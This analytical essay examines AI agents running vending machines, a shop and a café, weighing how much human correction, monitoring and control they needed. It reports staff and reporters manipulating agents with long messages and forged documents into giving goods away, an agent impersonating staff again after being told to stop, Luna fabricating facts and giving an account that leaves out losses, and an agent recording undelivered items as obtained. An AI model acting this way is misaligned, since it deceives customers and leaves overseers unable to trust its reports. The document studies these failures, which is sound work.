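The fullest record of a correction is from the Happy Hour, the promotion in which an agent priced everything at $1 to increase sales. Andon Labs published parts of the conversation with the customers' names changed. A customer called "Adam" ordered a $10 bundle, three tungsten cubes and the Tesla Cybertruck for a total of $14.

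"Mark" found nothing worth buying in stock and asked for credit to use later. The agent offered $50 of credit for $1. "Ben" then asked for a thousand of these credits. At first the agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to do the math correctly, and it agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000, plus $13 for his other orders, out of the new credit, so he apparently paid nothing. It calculated that $48,987 of credit remained.

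The question about whether the Happy Hour was financially viable probably came from a customer, because the agent mentioned a warning from "Craig", whom it called a trusted advisor, in its appeal to Andon Labs. The agent began the appeal by listing customer loyalty and Ben's "major cash injection" as successes. It then compared the $493,345 cost of the promised goods with $40 of revenue and a bank balance of about $1,001, and asked whether to revise some of the orders to avoid insolvency. In the end, the agent canceled orders from the promotion.

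A person raised the problem, and the agent did the calculations and asked for help. Andon Labs did not publish its reply, so it is unclear who decided on the cancellations. If the staff told the agent to cancel, they made the episode's most important business decision, but if they only asked what it thought it should do, the agent deserves some credit for resolving the problem.

The correction also saved much less than $493,345, since the agent could not spend more than the roughly $1,000 in its account. The store credit was a bigger risk over time. Ben's share alone was about three and a half times the sales of all seven Andon Labs machines up to August 2025, and Ben could have used it to empty the machine after every delivery. But the operators would hardly have let that go on for long, so the correction probably prevented a loss of hundreds of dollars, or $1,000 at most.

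### Reminders, and how long they lasted

In Andon Labs' experience, it helped to remind an agent that it was supposed to make a profit and to ask whether its plan was feasible. Employees or well-meaning customers could do this, and it helped counter the steady flow of exploitative requests. The company did not say how many reminders its staff sent.

This kind of reminder gave the agent no new information, because its task had been to make a profit from the start. The Happy Hour agent could add up its promised costs as soon as someone raised the subject, but it had not done so while it was giving customers trust scores of 10 out of 10. One customer had asked it to include these scores in every message.

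An operator's reminder to the agent takes seconds to type, so it adds almost nothing to the wage bill. It matters more in judging how much of the managing the agent did, because running a snack fridge involves few hard decisions, and a large part of the job is remembering what the shop is for when people ask for strange things.

The effect of a correction could also wear off quickly. In phase one, an employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to get rid of discount codes. Anthropic reported that Claudius was offering them again within days.

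One likely reason is how its memory worked. Petersson told Latent Space that the original Vending-Bench used a sliding window, which shows the model only the most recent part of its history, and that Project Vend began with almost the same code. After enough new messages, a correction would have dropped out of view unless Claudius had written it down. Forgetting does not explain every relapse, though. PYMNTS reports that the Stockholm café's agent impersonated staff because it thought officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under a different colleague's name, which looks more like a narrow reading of the instruction than a lapse of memory.

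Somebody also had to notice when an agent needed correcting. Besides reading customer conversations by hand, Andon Labs ran other AI models that monitored the agents and reported obvious misbehavior as it happened. These received only a short stretch of messages at a time, so they often could not check whether an agent's claims were true. The company also occasionally had a reasoning model search the agents' full history for problems that developed more slowly. All this reading probably took people far longer than writing the corrections. Some of it was safety research that no vending company would pay for, but an ordinary company using these agents would have needed to do at least some of the reading.

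The chief executive agent's crisis over unpaid refunds, logged at 7:09 in the evening, gives some idea of how the agents coped when nobody answered. Andon Labs treated it as an extreme case of a wider tendency for the agents' language to become more grandiose the longer they messaged each other. In the worst cases, everything seemed so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

Only the staff could pay refunds, so the delay was not the agent's fault. A human manager without access to the money could not have paid them either, but could have told the customers that their refunds would come in the morning. A shop using these agents therefore needed people on call outside office hours, both to answer customers and to keep the agents from acting agitated.

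### Taking back control

Petersson told Latent Space that in phase two the operators forcefully instructed the new chief executive agent to put profit first and asked Claudius to hold a vote on the agent's name. One employee persuaded Claudius that every Apple employee supported a particular suggestion, which then received 164,000 votes.

In Anthropic's account, an employee named Mihir proposed the name "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused the name with the job and announced Mihir as the new chief executive. Petersson remembered a more deliberate takeover, in which the winner told Claudius that the vote was for the job and got friends to take part.

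Anthropic says the overseers took back control, while Petersson says Mihir resigned the next day. Both accounts may be right, since Mihir could have given up the title before the operators installed Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen. Petersson could not recall how Seymour Cash came to take over. How the operators made the change is also unknown. They could have rewritten Claudius's instructions, edited its notes or told it on Slack who was in charge.

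The reversal probably saved little money, because Mihir held the title so briefly. It does show that the operators controlled the appointment. Claudius could run a vote on the chief executive's name, but the operators had already decided to have a chief executive and which agent would fill the role.

The operators seem not to have reversed a similar takeover in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. A reporter used forged board minutes to convince the agents that a board had suspended Seymour Cash's authority, and everything in the machine became free. Stern's article in To Vima does not mention the operators restoring Seymour Cash's powers before Andon Labs shut the business down. Anthropic wanted an adversarial test there, so leaving the agents alone made sense. The San Francisco shop might have ended up the same way if its overseers had not intervened.

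### The blue blazer

Claudius's strangest breakdown ended without any reported reset. It began on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, when Claudius imagined the conversation with Sarah and threatened to find another restocking service. Lewis-Kraus reports that Claudius also claimed to have phoned Andon Labs' main office. Backlund tried to calm it by explaining that it had hallucinated the call and that the company had no main office. Claudius answered that it had been there in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

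The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry things. Claudius responded as if alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Claudius then noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting at which Anthropic security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to work. Anthropic wrote that it was not entirely clear why the episode happened or how Claudius recovered.

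On this account, the agent dropped its human role on its own, though it relied on a false explanation to do so. People had been correcting it since the previous afternoon without obvious effect, although their objections may have made the role harder to keep up. The operators' setup may also have contributed to the confusion. For example, Claudius's instructions described its messages as email when they went through Slack.

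Anthropic did not say whether anyone removed the invented meeting from Claudius's notes. If the entry stayed, Claudius ran the rest of the trial with a record that people had tampered with its beliefs as a prank.

### Restarts and repairs

None of the accounts of the vending machines, the shop or the café describes an operator editing an agent's memory or correcting its ledger, and none records how often anyone restarted an agent. These interventions may still have happened. Backlund complained to Latent Space that the early Project Vend code made an agent "hard to restart", which suggests that someone had tried.

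The operators sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been talking all night about "eternal transcendence", and presumably somebody had to interrupt them. One of Seymour Cash's messages gives a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes. In the newsroom, Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have unraveled because its context window, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up. Clearing old messages would have been an obvious remedy, but To Vima does not mention anyone trying it.

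Stern wrote that the newsroom's first version of Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. Under the instructions from Anthropic's office, an agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, yet the newsroom machine kept trading with a second version. Stern may have meant the shop's total losses, in which case the balance could still have been positive. Otherwise the operators must have added money or ignored the rule, and either would have given the second version a start that an ordinary bankrupt business does not get.

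Andon Market's agent, Luna, wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's 13th day, that it had reported a broken checkout tool to "the Board" at once because it could not work around it. The Board presumably means Andon Labs' staff. Luna also listed "strategic uncertainties" among the things it took to them, without giving an example. Advice on strategy would be stronger evidence that people helped run the business than the repair, since most shops pay someone to fix the till. The post is weak evidence either way, because Andon Labs' agents have often invented facts about their own work.

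### What changed in phase two

For phase two, the operators changed how Claudius handled all later sales. Anthropic described most of the changes in December 2025, and Backlund explained the parallel copies to Latent Space.

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Database of customers, suppliers and orders | Claudius lost track of earlier dealings |
| Purchase cost visible for every item | It sold stock for less than it had paid |
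| Web browser and better research tools | It quoted prices without looking them up |
| Payment links | Customers could order goods and then not pay |
| Compulsory check of price and delivery time | It promised low prices and quick delivery |
| Stronger instructions | It gave unwise discounts, and the agents chatted all night |
| Parallel copies with some shared memory | One agent had to jump between many Slack threads |
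| Chief executive agent | Claudius gave too much away |
| Merchandise agent | Custom orders competed with snacks for Claudius's attention |
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 3.7 was a weaker model |

Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defenses against manipulation. It had suggested several of the changes in June 2025, when it wrote that stronger instructions, better search tools and a customer database would probably help. In the same report, it said it expected better models to help. The operators then upgraded the model and made the other changes at the same time, so the later profits fit either prediction.

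A little algebra shows why nobody can credit the improvement to the model alone. Write y(m, s) for the weekly profit with model m and setup s. Phase one gives y(old, old) and phase two gives y(new, new). The difference between them is

y(new, new) − y(old, old) = M + S + I

where M is what the new model would have added with the old setup, S is what the new setup would have added with the old model, and I is any extra gain or loss from having both together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop went from losing $100 a week to making $200. The new model alone might have added $50 and the new setup alone $100, which leaves $150 that appeared only because a better model could make good use of a browser and a database. Many other splits would add up to the same $300. To find the right one, the operators would have had to try the new model with the old tools and the old model with the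 new tools. Anthropic reported neither.

Other things also changed during phase two. The staff were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals, and Andon Labs bought the laser etching machine. Anthropic also thanked Amritha Kini and Ryan O'Holleran for "some sales advice", though it is unclear whether they advised the agents or the operators. The operators kept changing the system throughout, so phase two was a series of different setups.

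The timing hints that the newer model helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart showing heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October, just after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. But Anthropic did not say when Claudius switched to the new model, and the operators were changing other things in the same months.

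Anthropic praised the compulsory checks and thought the chief executive agent might even have been a hindrance, but it did not compare the effect of either with that of the newer models. Its evidence is therefore not enough to support The Decoder's conclusion that structure did more for profits than raw intelligence.

### Three attempts at a cleaner comparison

Reporters in the Wall Street Journal trial tried two versions of the system, but the trial does not separate the effect of the model from that of the setup because the operators changed both at once. After a week, they replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 and added the chief executive agent. According to To Vima, the second version refused price cuts and special requests for a while before the reporters got around it. The size of the audience also mattered. The first version kept strictly to its rules when only a handful of journalists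 could talk to it, but followed them less strictly after nearly 70 joined the channel.

Simulations give better evidence that a newer model can earn more with the same setup, at least from simulated customers. Andon Labs runs every model in Vending-Bench 2 with the same simple tools and instructions. In 2026, its founders told Latent Space that Claude Opus 4.7 was far ahead of the other models. It is still unknown how much of the improvement in Anthropic's offices came from newer models alone.

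The operators of the Stockholm café changed the model while the business was running. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported in June that the agent, Mona, had moved from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista there, believed that Andon Labs wanted to see how differently the new model would manage the business. Mona had been relaxed and flexible at first, but now it checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some.

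Little changed here except the model, but the new model took over a business in trouble. A screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of an original 300,000, a loss of about 94 percent. Daily Sabah reported in May that less than $5,000 remained, which suggests that most of the money had gone by then, probably under Gemini. The new strictness may be partly a response to the low balance, since a manager with so little cash has good reason to count boxes. The café's total loss is also a poor measure of GPT 5.5, because much of it came from another model's purchases.

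### Tools and procedures for human employees

Anthropic joked that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy by making checks compulsory, since procedures give a company a kind of institutional memory. This suggests that the rebuilding is not in itself a reason to discount phase two, because human employees get tools and procedures too. A new manager in a chain of shops gets a stock system that shows what each item cost, a customer database, and a manual that requires checking the supplier's price before quoting one, and people still credit the manager with running the shop.

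The reply is convincing for tools that any manager would have had from the first day, such as an easy way to see what the stock cost. Giving Claudius that information removed a handicap, and phase one may have made the model look worse than it was.

That argument is less convincing for rules that the operators wrote after watching this particular agent fail. A capable human who lost money on a batch of metal cubes would probably look up the cost before quoting a price for the next one. Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes in phase one, so the operators learned from them and added rules to its instructions. Such rules also help mainly with mistakes that people have already seen. In phase two, the agents became much better at pricing but later came close to making an illegal contract for onions.

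The cost of rebuilding per shop depends on how many shops share the work. In a hypothetical example, 200 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would cost $20,000, which is more than the roughly $14,000 that Andon Labs' seven machines had taken in by August 2025. Spread over 1,000 machines, the same work would cost $20 per machine, but only if the software works in each new office without further changes. The rebuilt agents lasted about two weeks in the newsroom, though more people there were trying to bankrupt the vending machine than would be in most offices.

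The reply also supports a more modest claim than the one the trials set out to test, since the results are better evidence about a shop manager who works for a head office than about an owner. The phase one instructions described Claudius as the owner of a vending machine, but in phase two the operators made an owner's decisions about what records to keep, how to set prices and whether to appoint a chief executive.

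Newer models seem to need less of this structure. Backlund told Latent Space that with the latest Sonnet model, Seymour Cash had taken over new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and needed a strict boss less. The models were still poor at working out which tools they needed. When Andon Labs let them build their own tools for a similar simulated business, they tended to produce inventory systems with unnecessary features instead of starting with something simple and improving it. Backlund thought this would very likely change.

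## Customers who helped the shop and customers who worked against it

Customers in the office trials could message the agent on Slack at any time, and they did so to suggest products, report late deliveries, warn the agent about mistakes and talk it into bad deals. This unpaid input both raised and lowered the shops' profits.

### Advice from colleagues

In phase one, Claudius was responding to requests about what to stock when a customer, an Anthropic employee, suggested that it take pre-orders for specialized items instead. Claudius then announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack, which Anthropic counted among the few things it did well. Pre-orders should have reduced the risk of unsold stock, because the shop would have a buyer before it spent any money.

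Ordinary shops get suggestions too, and a good manager picks out the useful ones, so the idea need not count against Claudius. But the agents were poor at telling good suggestions from bad, so they depended on customers to make sensible ones. One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, and missed a profit of as much as $85 before delivery. When a customer at another machine suggested selling gym membership cards, the agents responded enthusiastically. In an exchange printed in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), one of them forecast more than $500 a month "with zero risk", and the chief executive agent called the plan a transformation of its empire. Andon Labs does not mention any sales of the cards. Another Andon Labs agent created its own board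 of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

Customers also stepped in when the agents were about to break the law. During phase two, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. According to Anthropic, neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash saw a problem. Seymour Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, a total of $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop and the engineer would then settle the difference between 65 cents and the actual price. If P is the January price per pound in dollars, the shop would have gained

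400 × (0.65 − P)

Seymour Cash had taken 65 cents as the middle of one supplier's range of 50 to 80 cents for onions. The plan was a bet on onion prices. Within that range, the shop could have gained or lost at most $60, and on average it would have roughly broken even. Another employee told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that Anthropic says bans contracts of this kind, and Seymour Cash canceled the plan.

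A member of Anthropic's education team reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had no way of identifying them. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the pay was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down, adding that the chief executive would have had to approve the job anyway.

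Neither warning saved the shop much money. The onions put about $60 at risk, and an Anthropic employee was unlikely to start working shifts at the shop. The warnings matter more as evidence of how much people did to manage the shop, since the agents had been ready to go ahead in both cases.

Both warnings came from colleagues who were not negotiating with the agents but could apparently read the conversations. One of them happened to know about an obscure law on onions. If a customer were chatting privately with a vending machine in a train station, nobody else would see the conversation and be able to object.

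### Demand in a captive office

Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that a vending machine appealed partly because people would walk past it even if its manager was bad, whereas a new online store would probably go unnoticed. The offices supplied those passers-by, but Andon Market has had to attract its own. Slashdot's headline about SFGate's September 2026 visit there includes the words "No Customers".

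Many people in the offices also bought things for fun. Petersson said in the same interview that the agent had become perhaps the biggest source of internal jokes at every company with a machine. Andon Labs gave it a memory of individual customers partly to make it more fun to talk to. Lewis-Kraus reports that one Anthropic engineer's request for a tungsten cube led to near-universal demand for metal objects there, and staff said cubes sat on almost all the desks. Demand would probably have been lower at a company in another field, such as accounting.

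Anthropic's rules may have helped Claudius sell branded goods. Its most popular custom product in phase two was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Lewis-Kraus writes that Anthropic banned nearly all company merchandise for security reasons. If the ban still applied to goods from other sources, Claudius had very little competition, an advantage it would not have in most offices.

The office also reduced demand in some ways. Claudius might have sold more Coke Zero, for example, at a company that did not give it away.

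Customers' enthusiasm for metal cubes increased the shop's losses while Claudius was selling them below cost. The same enthusiasm would have helped in phase two, once the agents had learned to charge more than cost.

If novelty was supporting sales, they should have fallen as people got used to the shop. Anthropic wrote that an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal", yet profits continued. But those profits include the machines in New York and London, where new customers could have made up for bored ones in San Francisco. Only sales figures for each location would show whether this happened.

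Andon Labs' figures for August 2025 are also consistent with a large novelty effect. Sales of about $14,000 to about 500 users since the machines opened come to roughly $28 a person, and a couple of purchases made out of curiosity could account for much of that.

### Staff who set out to fool the agents

Other customers cost the shops money on purpose. Andon Labs wrote that at the AI and technology companies that had its machines, people tried several times on most days to fool each deployment's agents or get them to misbehave. The company welcomed this as crowdsourced safety testing and accepted that it made the trials less realistic. The shops' accounts therefore included the cost of safety testing that an ordinary vending company would not do.

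In phase one, customers talked Claudius into providing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. According to Lewis-Kraus, Claudius also accepted codes that employees had made up, including one for 100 percent off. In phase two, staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Some tricks were harmless, such as persuading Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji.

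Backlund said Claudius was fairly good at resisting attempts to fool it in one or two messages, but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more. Few people who just want a bag of chips would write ten messages to save a dollar. The employees often tried to fool Claudius for entertainment, and many knew far more about language models than the average customer.

Andon Labs' founders disagreed in the interview about how much customers' behavior distorted the trials. Petersson thought the machines at AI labs were probably less realistic than the simulation. Backlund replied that people would try to mess with any agent they could chat with. Petersson agreed but argued that customers who did not know an AI was running the machine would behave more like the simulated ones.

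Backlund's point applies to any shop that, like these, lets customers negotiate by chat. Strangers might try fewer tricks for fun than colleagues of the people running the trial would, but they would have more reason to try profitable ones. Some losses from manipulation therefore belong in the agents' results, and an adjustment should remove only the losses caused by unusually skilled and playful customers.

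Customers' behavior also makes it harder to compare models. Andon Labs ran a machine at xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, and Petersson had the impression that Grok was harder to manipulate than Claude. He also thought people adapted to the model, with Anthropic's staff treating the more emotional Claude as a pet or mascot and xAI's staff perhaps trying more sophisticated tricks. A difference in profits between the two offices could be due as much to the customers as to the models.

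### Gentler customers in phase two

Anthropic acknowledged that during phase two its staff "had begun to tire of pressuring Claudius for deals," and that this helped the business. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* raises the possibility that this was the only reason it became profitable.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent under Seymour Cash, but Anthropic did not publish the number of requests, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from stricter agents and how much from customers asking less often. If customers asked as often as before, the share of requests granted fell by about 80 percent. If they asked half as often, the share fell by about 60 percent. If they asked only a fifth as often, the share did not change.

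Anthropic's figures for Seymour Cash's refusals and approvals imply that Claudius forwarded more than 900 requests for lenient treatment. Some of these probably concerned genuine problems with orders, but so many requests suggest that customers had not stopped asking for favors. Anthropic also wrote that its staff asked for fewer favors largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

Blockworks' suggestion is therefore probably too strong. Gentler customers may well explain part of the fall in discounts, but they do not explain why Claudius got better at setting prices. The compulsory price checks are a more likely reason for that improvement.

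### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic went to the Wall Street Journal to find customers who had not yet lost interest. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that the trial lasted three weeks and that Claudius began with $1,000. Wilkins writes as if Claudius and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, had started together. Stern, who looked after the machine and is the better source, wrote that Cash arrived with the second version.

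| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Time in charge | About a week | About two weeks |
| AI chief executive | None | Seymour Cash |
| Customers | A handful of reporters, then nearly 70 | The larger group |
| Outcome | Gave goods away | Held out for a while, then gave goods away |

Besides Stern's stocking and counting, a person had to approve purchases at first. Wilkins reports that Claudius could later place orders of up to $80 by itself, so a person may not have approved the live fish or the wine. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the limit, so either a person allowed that order or the limit failed. The limit also did little to protect the $1,000, since thirteen $80 orders would have used it up.

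The largest losses probably came from pricing, which the spending limit did not cover. One reporter exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius before it agreed to give everything away for two hours. A colleague then persuaded it to stop charging altogether. Seymour Cash, a second agent, ended the free promotion, but gave in after brief resistance when the first reporter used false documents to undermine its authority. In Anthropic's offices, Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which may be why it offered only temporary protection here too.

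Accounts of the loss differ slightly. Wilkins reports that Claudius ended about $1,000 in debt, while Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that it was more than $1,000 in the red after three weeks. Stern gave the figure of more than $1,000 for the first version alone, in which case the final loss was presumably larger. A total loss of more than $1,000 would have used up the shop's starting money, while a debt of more than $1,000 would mean it lost over $2,000. Some of the loss may have been ordinary theft from the unlocked machine.

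The result is a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary office. At a minute each, 140 messages would take more than two hours of a reporter's working time, and hardly anyone without a story to write would do that for free snacks. But the result still shows a serious weakness, because one or two determined people were enough to make everything free for everyone. Such a person might take longer to appear in an ordinary office, but could do just as much damage.

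### Fortune's conference order

Journalists at Fortune tested a newer agent, Vendo, in 2026, before the magazine's conference for chief operating officers in Arizona. According to Lichtenberg, about 25 editors and reporters asked Vendo to buy things that people would need at the conference. This was narrower than the "full control over a business" that Fortune mentions in the description of its video *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026). Lichtenberg reports no sales or profit, so the test is better evidence about purchasing than about running a shop.

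The journalists immediately tried to get Vendo to misbehave. It refused to supply firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a request backed by a forged letter from the hotel. This looks better than the newsroom agents' response to false documents, but a single letter is a much weaker test than 140 messages, and Claudius had also usually resisted short attempts.

Ordinary requests caused more trouble. Vendo received dozens of them at once, lost track of several orders and recorded items as obtained when they weren't. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said the agent was very good with a single task but became overwhelmed when people asked for a hundred things in parallel. Most of this failure should count as part of the agent's performance, because any office manager has to handle simultaneous requests from many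 colleagues, though prank requests may have added to the load.

It is unclear from either Fortune account who completed the purchases. By June 2026, Andon Labs' vending agents could buy from Amazon themselves, so Vendo may have placed the orders. A person paying for each item would have had a good chance of noticing that some were missing, which is slight evidence that no person was paying for them.

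It is just as unclear who discovered the missing orders. Vendo deserves credit for the recovery if it found the mistake by checking its own notes, but the credit belongs to a customer if a journalist asked where the goods were. Someone also had to receive the late delivery and carry it to the conference.

### Adjusting for unusual customers

To estimate what a shop would have earned from ordinary customers, its reported profit R needs three changes:

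R + H − N − A

Here H is the profit lost to tricks that ordinary customers would not have tried. N is the profit from purchases people made only because an AI ran the shop, and is negative if the agent sold those goods below cost. A is the loss that unusually helpful customers prevented.

Suppose a shop loses $100 in a week when pranks cost it $150, novelty brings in $20 and a customer's warning saves it $10. With ordinary customers, it would have made $20. In a later week, pranks cost it $20, novelty brings in $100, warnings save it $10 and it makes $200. With ordinary customers, it would have made $110 that week.

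The newsroom result needs the largest upward adjustment, because reporters deliberately caused much of the loss. Phase one at Anthropic probably needs a smaller upward adjustment, since its steepest loss came from cubes that Claudius underpriced for willing buyers. Phase two may need a downward adjustment, because customers pressed less for discounts, and new offices and demand for branded goods may have brought in sales that an ordinary vending company could not expect.

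## Shops with hired workers: Andon Market and Andon Café

The office vending machines of 2025 needed a person for a few minutes at a time, to fill a shelf or complete an order. A shop or café needs someone there whenever it is open, so the two businesses that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 have paid staff. Their hourly wages make this physical work easier to price than the help the office machines received. The staff also did some of the managing, because they were usually the first to notice that the agent had forgotten something.

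### Who did what at Andon Market

The founders of Andon Labs signed the San Francisco shop's three-year lease themselves. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That comes to $270,000 over the full term. The founders put the $100,000 budget in a bank account, gave the agent, Luna, a debit card and left it to find contractors, painters and staff. Luna could apparently use the card to buy stock without the human buyer who had stopped the office machines' worst orders.

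Blooloop, a trade site for visitor attractions, quotes Andon Labs as saying Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. In practice, the work was divided roughly as follows.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Lease, bank account and legal employment | Andon Labs |
| Brand, stock, prices, opening hours and decor | Luna |
| Building work and painting | Contractors whom Luna found |
| Job advertisements, phone interviews and choice of staff | Luna |
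| Opening up, stocking shelves, greeting customers and watching for theft | Employees |
| Quoting prices and taking payment | Luna, through a telephone and a tablet |
| Broken tools, missing software and hard choices | "The Board", presumably Andon Labs staff |
| Dismissing a worker | Luna recommended it; Andon Labs staff prompted, reviewed and completed it |

Luna hired three people, paying Felix Johnson $24 an hour and two women $22. It told the Times that Johnson had more experience. Andon Labs is their legal employer, guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection, Lichtenberg reports. So although Luna set the wages, Andon Labs would have to answer any legal claim about the pay gap.

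Método Viral's *AI opens store and hires employees all by itself* criticizes Luna for turning down applicants who were interested in the experiment but had no retail experience. The decision looks sensible in hindsight because Johnson had worked in shops for years, and an experienced clerk can keep a shop going under an unreliable manager.

### Days without staff

Luna's scheduling failed almost immediately. The shop opened on Friday, April 10, and Método Viral reports that Luna had not organized Saturday's shifts in time and made several attempts in quick succession to fix them. Particle News' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* also lists a day for which Luna scheduled nobody. Later that month, another scheduling mix-up closed the shop for three days, which cost about $750 in rent and brought in no revenue.

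Luna made mistakes with stock too. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them for sale.

The closures suggest that Andon Labs did avoid intervening. The company has about ten employees and is based in the same city, so someone could have rewritten the schedule or unlocked the door, but it apparently let the shop stay shut. This made the early results worse, but also a better guide to Luna's own ability to organize a shop.

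### The Board, and Luna's account of itself

The founders told the Times that Luna did much of the work after they had signed the lease and provided the money. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, an article for retailers, goes further and says the founders did not intervene and "only observed."

Luna's blog post from the shop's 13th day contradicts that. Luna was replying to skeptics on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs of its decisions. It wrote that it had recently ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged to sell art on consignment and changed the staff's schedules, all without prior human approval. But it wrote that it went to the Board for new capabilities, repairs and strategic advice, and asked the staff or the Board to do physical tasks.

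The post is weak evidence of how independent Luna was. An agent has only the information that reaches it through its messages, notes and tools. If someone at Andon Labs had edited its instructions or held back an email, Luna might have had no way to tell. In the first office trial, for example, Claudius did not know that its wholesaler was Andon Labs. Luna therefore could not check its own assurance that there was no team of engineers "pulling levers behind a curtain".

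Luna also makes things up. In a phone interview with NBC, it explained why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop does not sell tea. According to Moneywise, Luna emailed within minutes to admit the mistake and wrote that it struggled with "fabricating plausible-sounding details" under pressure in conversation. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists false statements by Luna about signing leases and ordering products. One of these may have been a claim that Luna had signed the shop's lease, which its founders had signed.

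Luna also wrote in the post that revenue was growing and cited schedule changes as an example of its independence, but left out the three-day closure, which happened at about the same time, and the $13,000 the shop had lost since opening. A human owner defending a new business might have done the same. Luna's admissions that it needed the Board are somewhat more believable than its claims of independence, because they weakened its case.

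### The dismissal

Andon Labs announced on August 14, 2026 that Luna had fired a worker. The company said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized The Decoder's report, says Luna finished its employee handbook six days before it hired the worker. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one shift, the worker, who was alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) counts 27 occasions on which Luna answered a late employee with "no worries", a total that must include other workers.

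*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides lateness. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then forbade it, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. On another day, the worker announced a second trip to a store, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

Andon Labs eventually intervened. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was really the right fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that an Andon Labs employee told Luna the worker had already received warnings. Luna first recommended a formal warning and changed this to dismissal only after more prompting.

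Under Luna's own handbook, a formal warning was the right next step for a worker who had not yet had one. Learning of earlier warnings was therefore a good reason for Luna to change its mind, although a manager should already have known about them. Asking whether the worker was really the right fit is more of a problem, because such a question usually makes it easy to guess which answer the boss wants, and language models often go along with what a person seems to want.

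*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann writes that Luna went through the procedure for ending the job and told the worker and the other staff. Both accounts can be true if Luna wrote the messages and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, ended the employment.

Their accounts of the months before are harder to reconcile. Stan writes that Luna had given progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training, but Luna also replied "no worries" 27 times. Luna may have done both at different times and then forgotten the warnings along with the handbook.

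Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. If the replays included the staff's prompts, they tested whether a model will dismiss someone after a person raises the matter. Luna had already failed by not raising it. Andon Labs acknowledged that it "had to remind her to act", and Petersson, its co-founder, said a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier.

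The delay cost the shop money because, Andon Labs wrote, the lateness left it closed for hours at a time, which lost sales and made customers begin to distrust its opening hours. The intervention therefore probably saved the business some money, but the management work it involved mattered more. People noticed the problem, found the relevant rule, supplied the missing facts and approved the result, while Luna contributed the rule and the recommendation.

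Luna was quicker to find a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and who Andon Labs thought might not be qualified. Barmann does not report whether the company hired this person. If Andon Labs staff rejected the candidate, that was their second personnel decision within a few weeks.

### What Luna's balance leaves out

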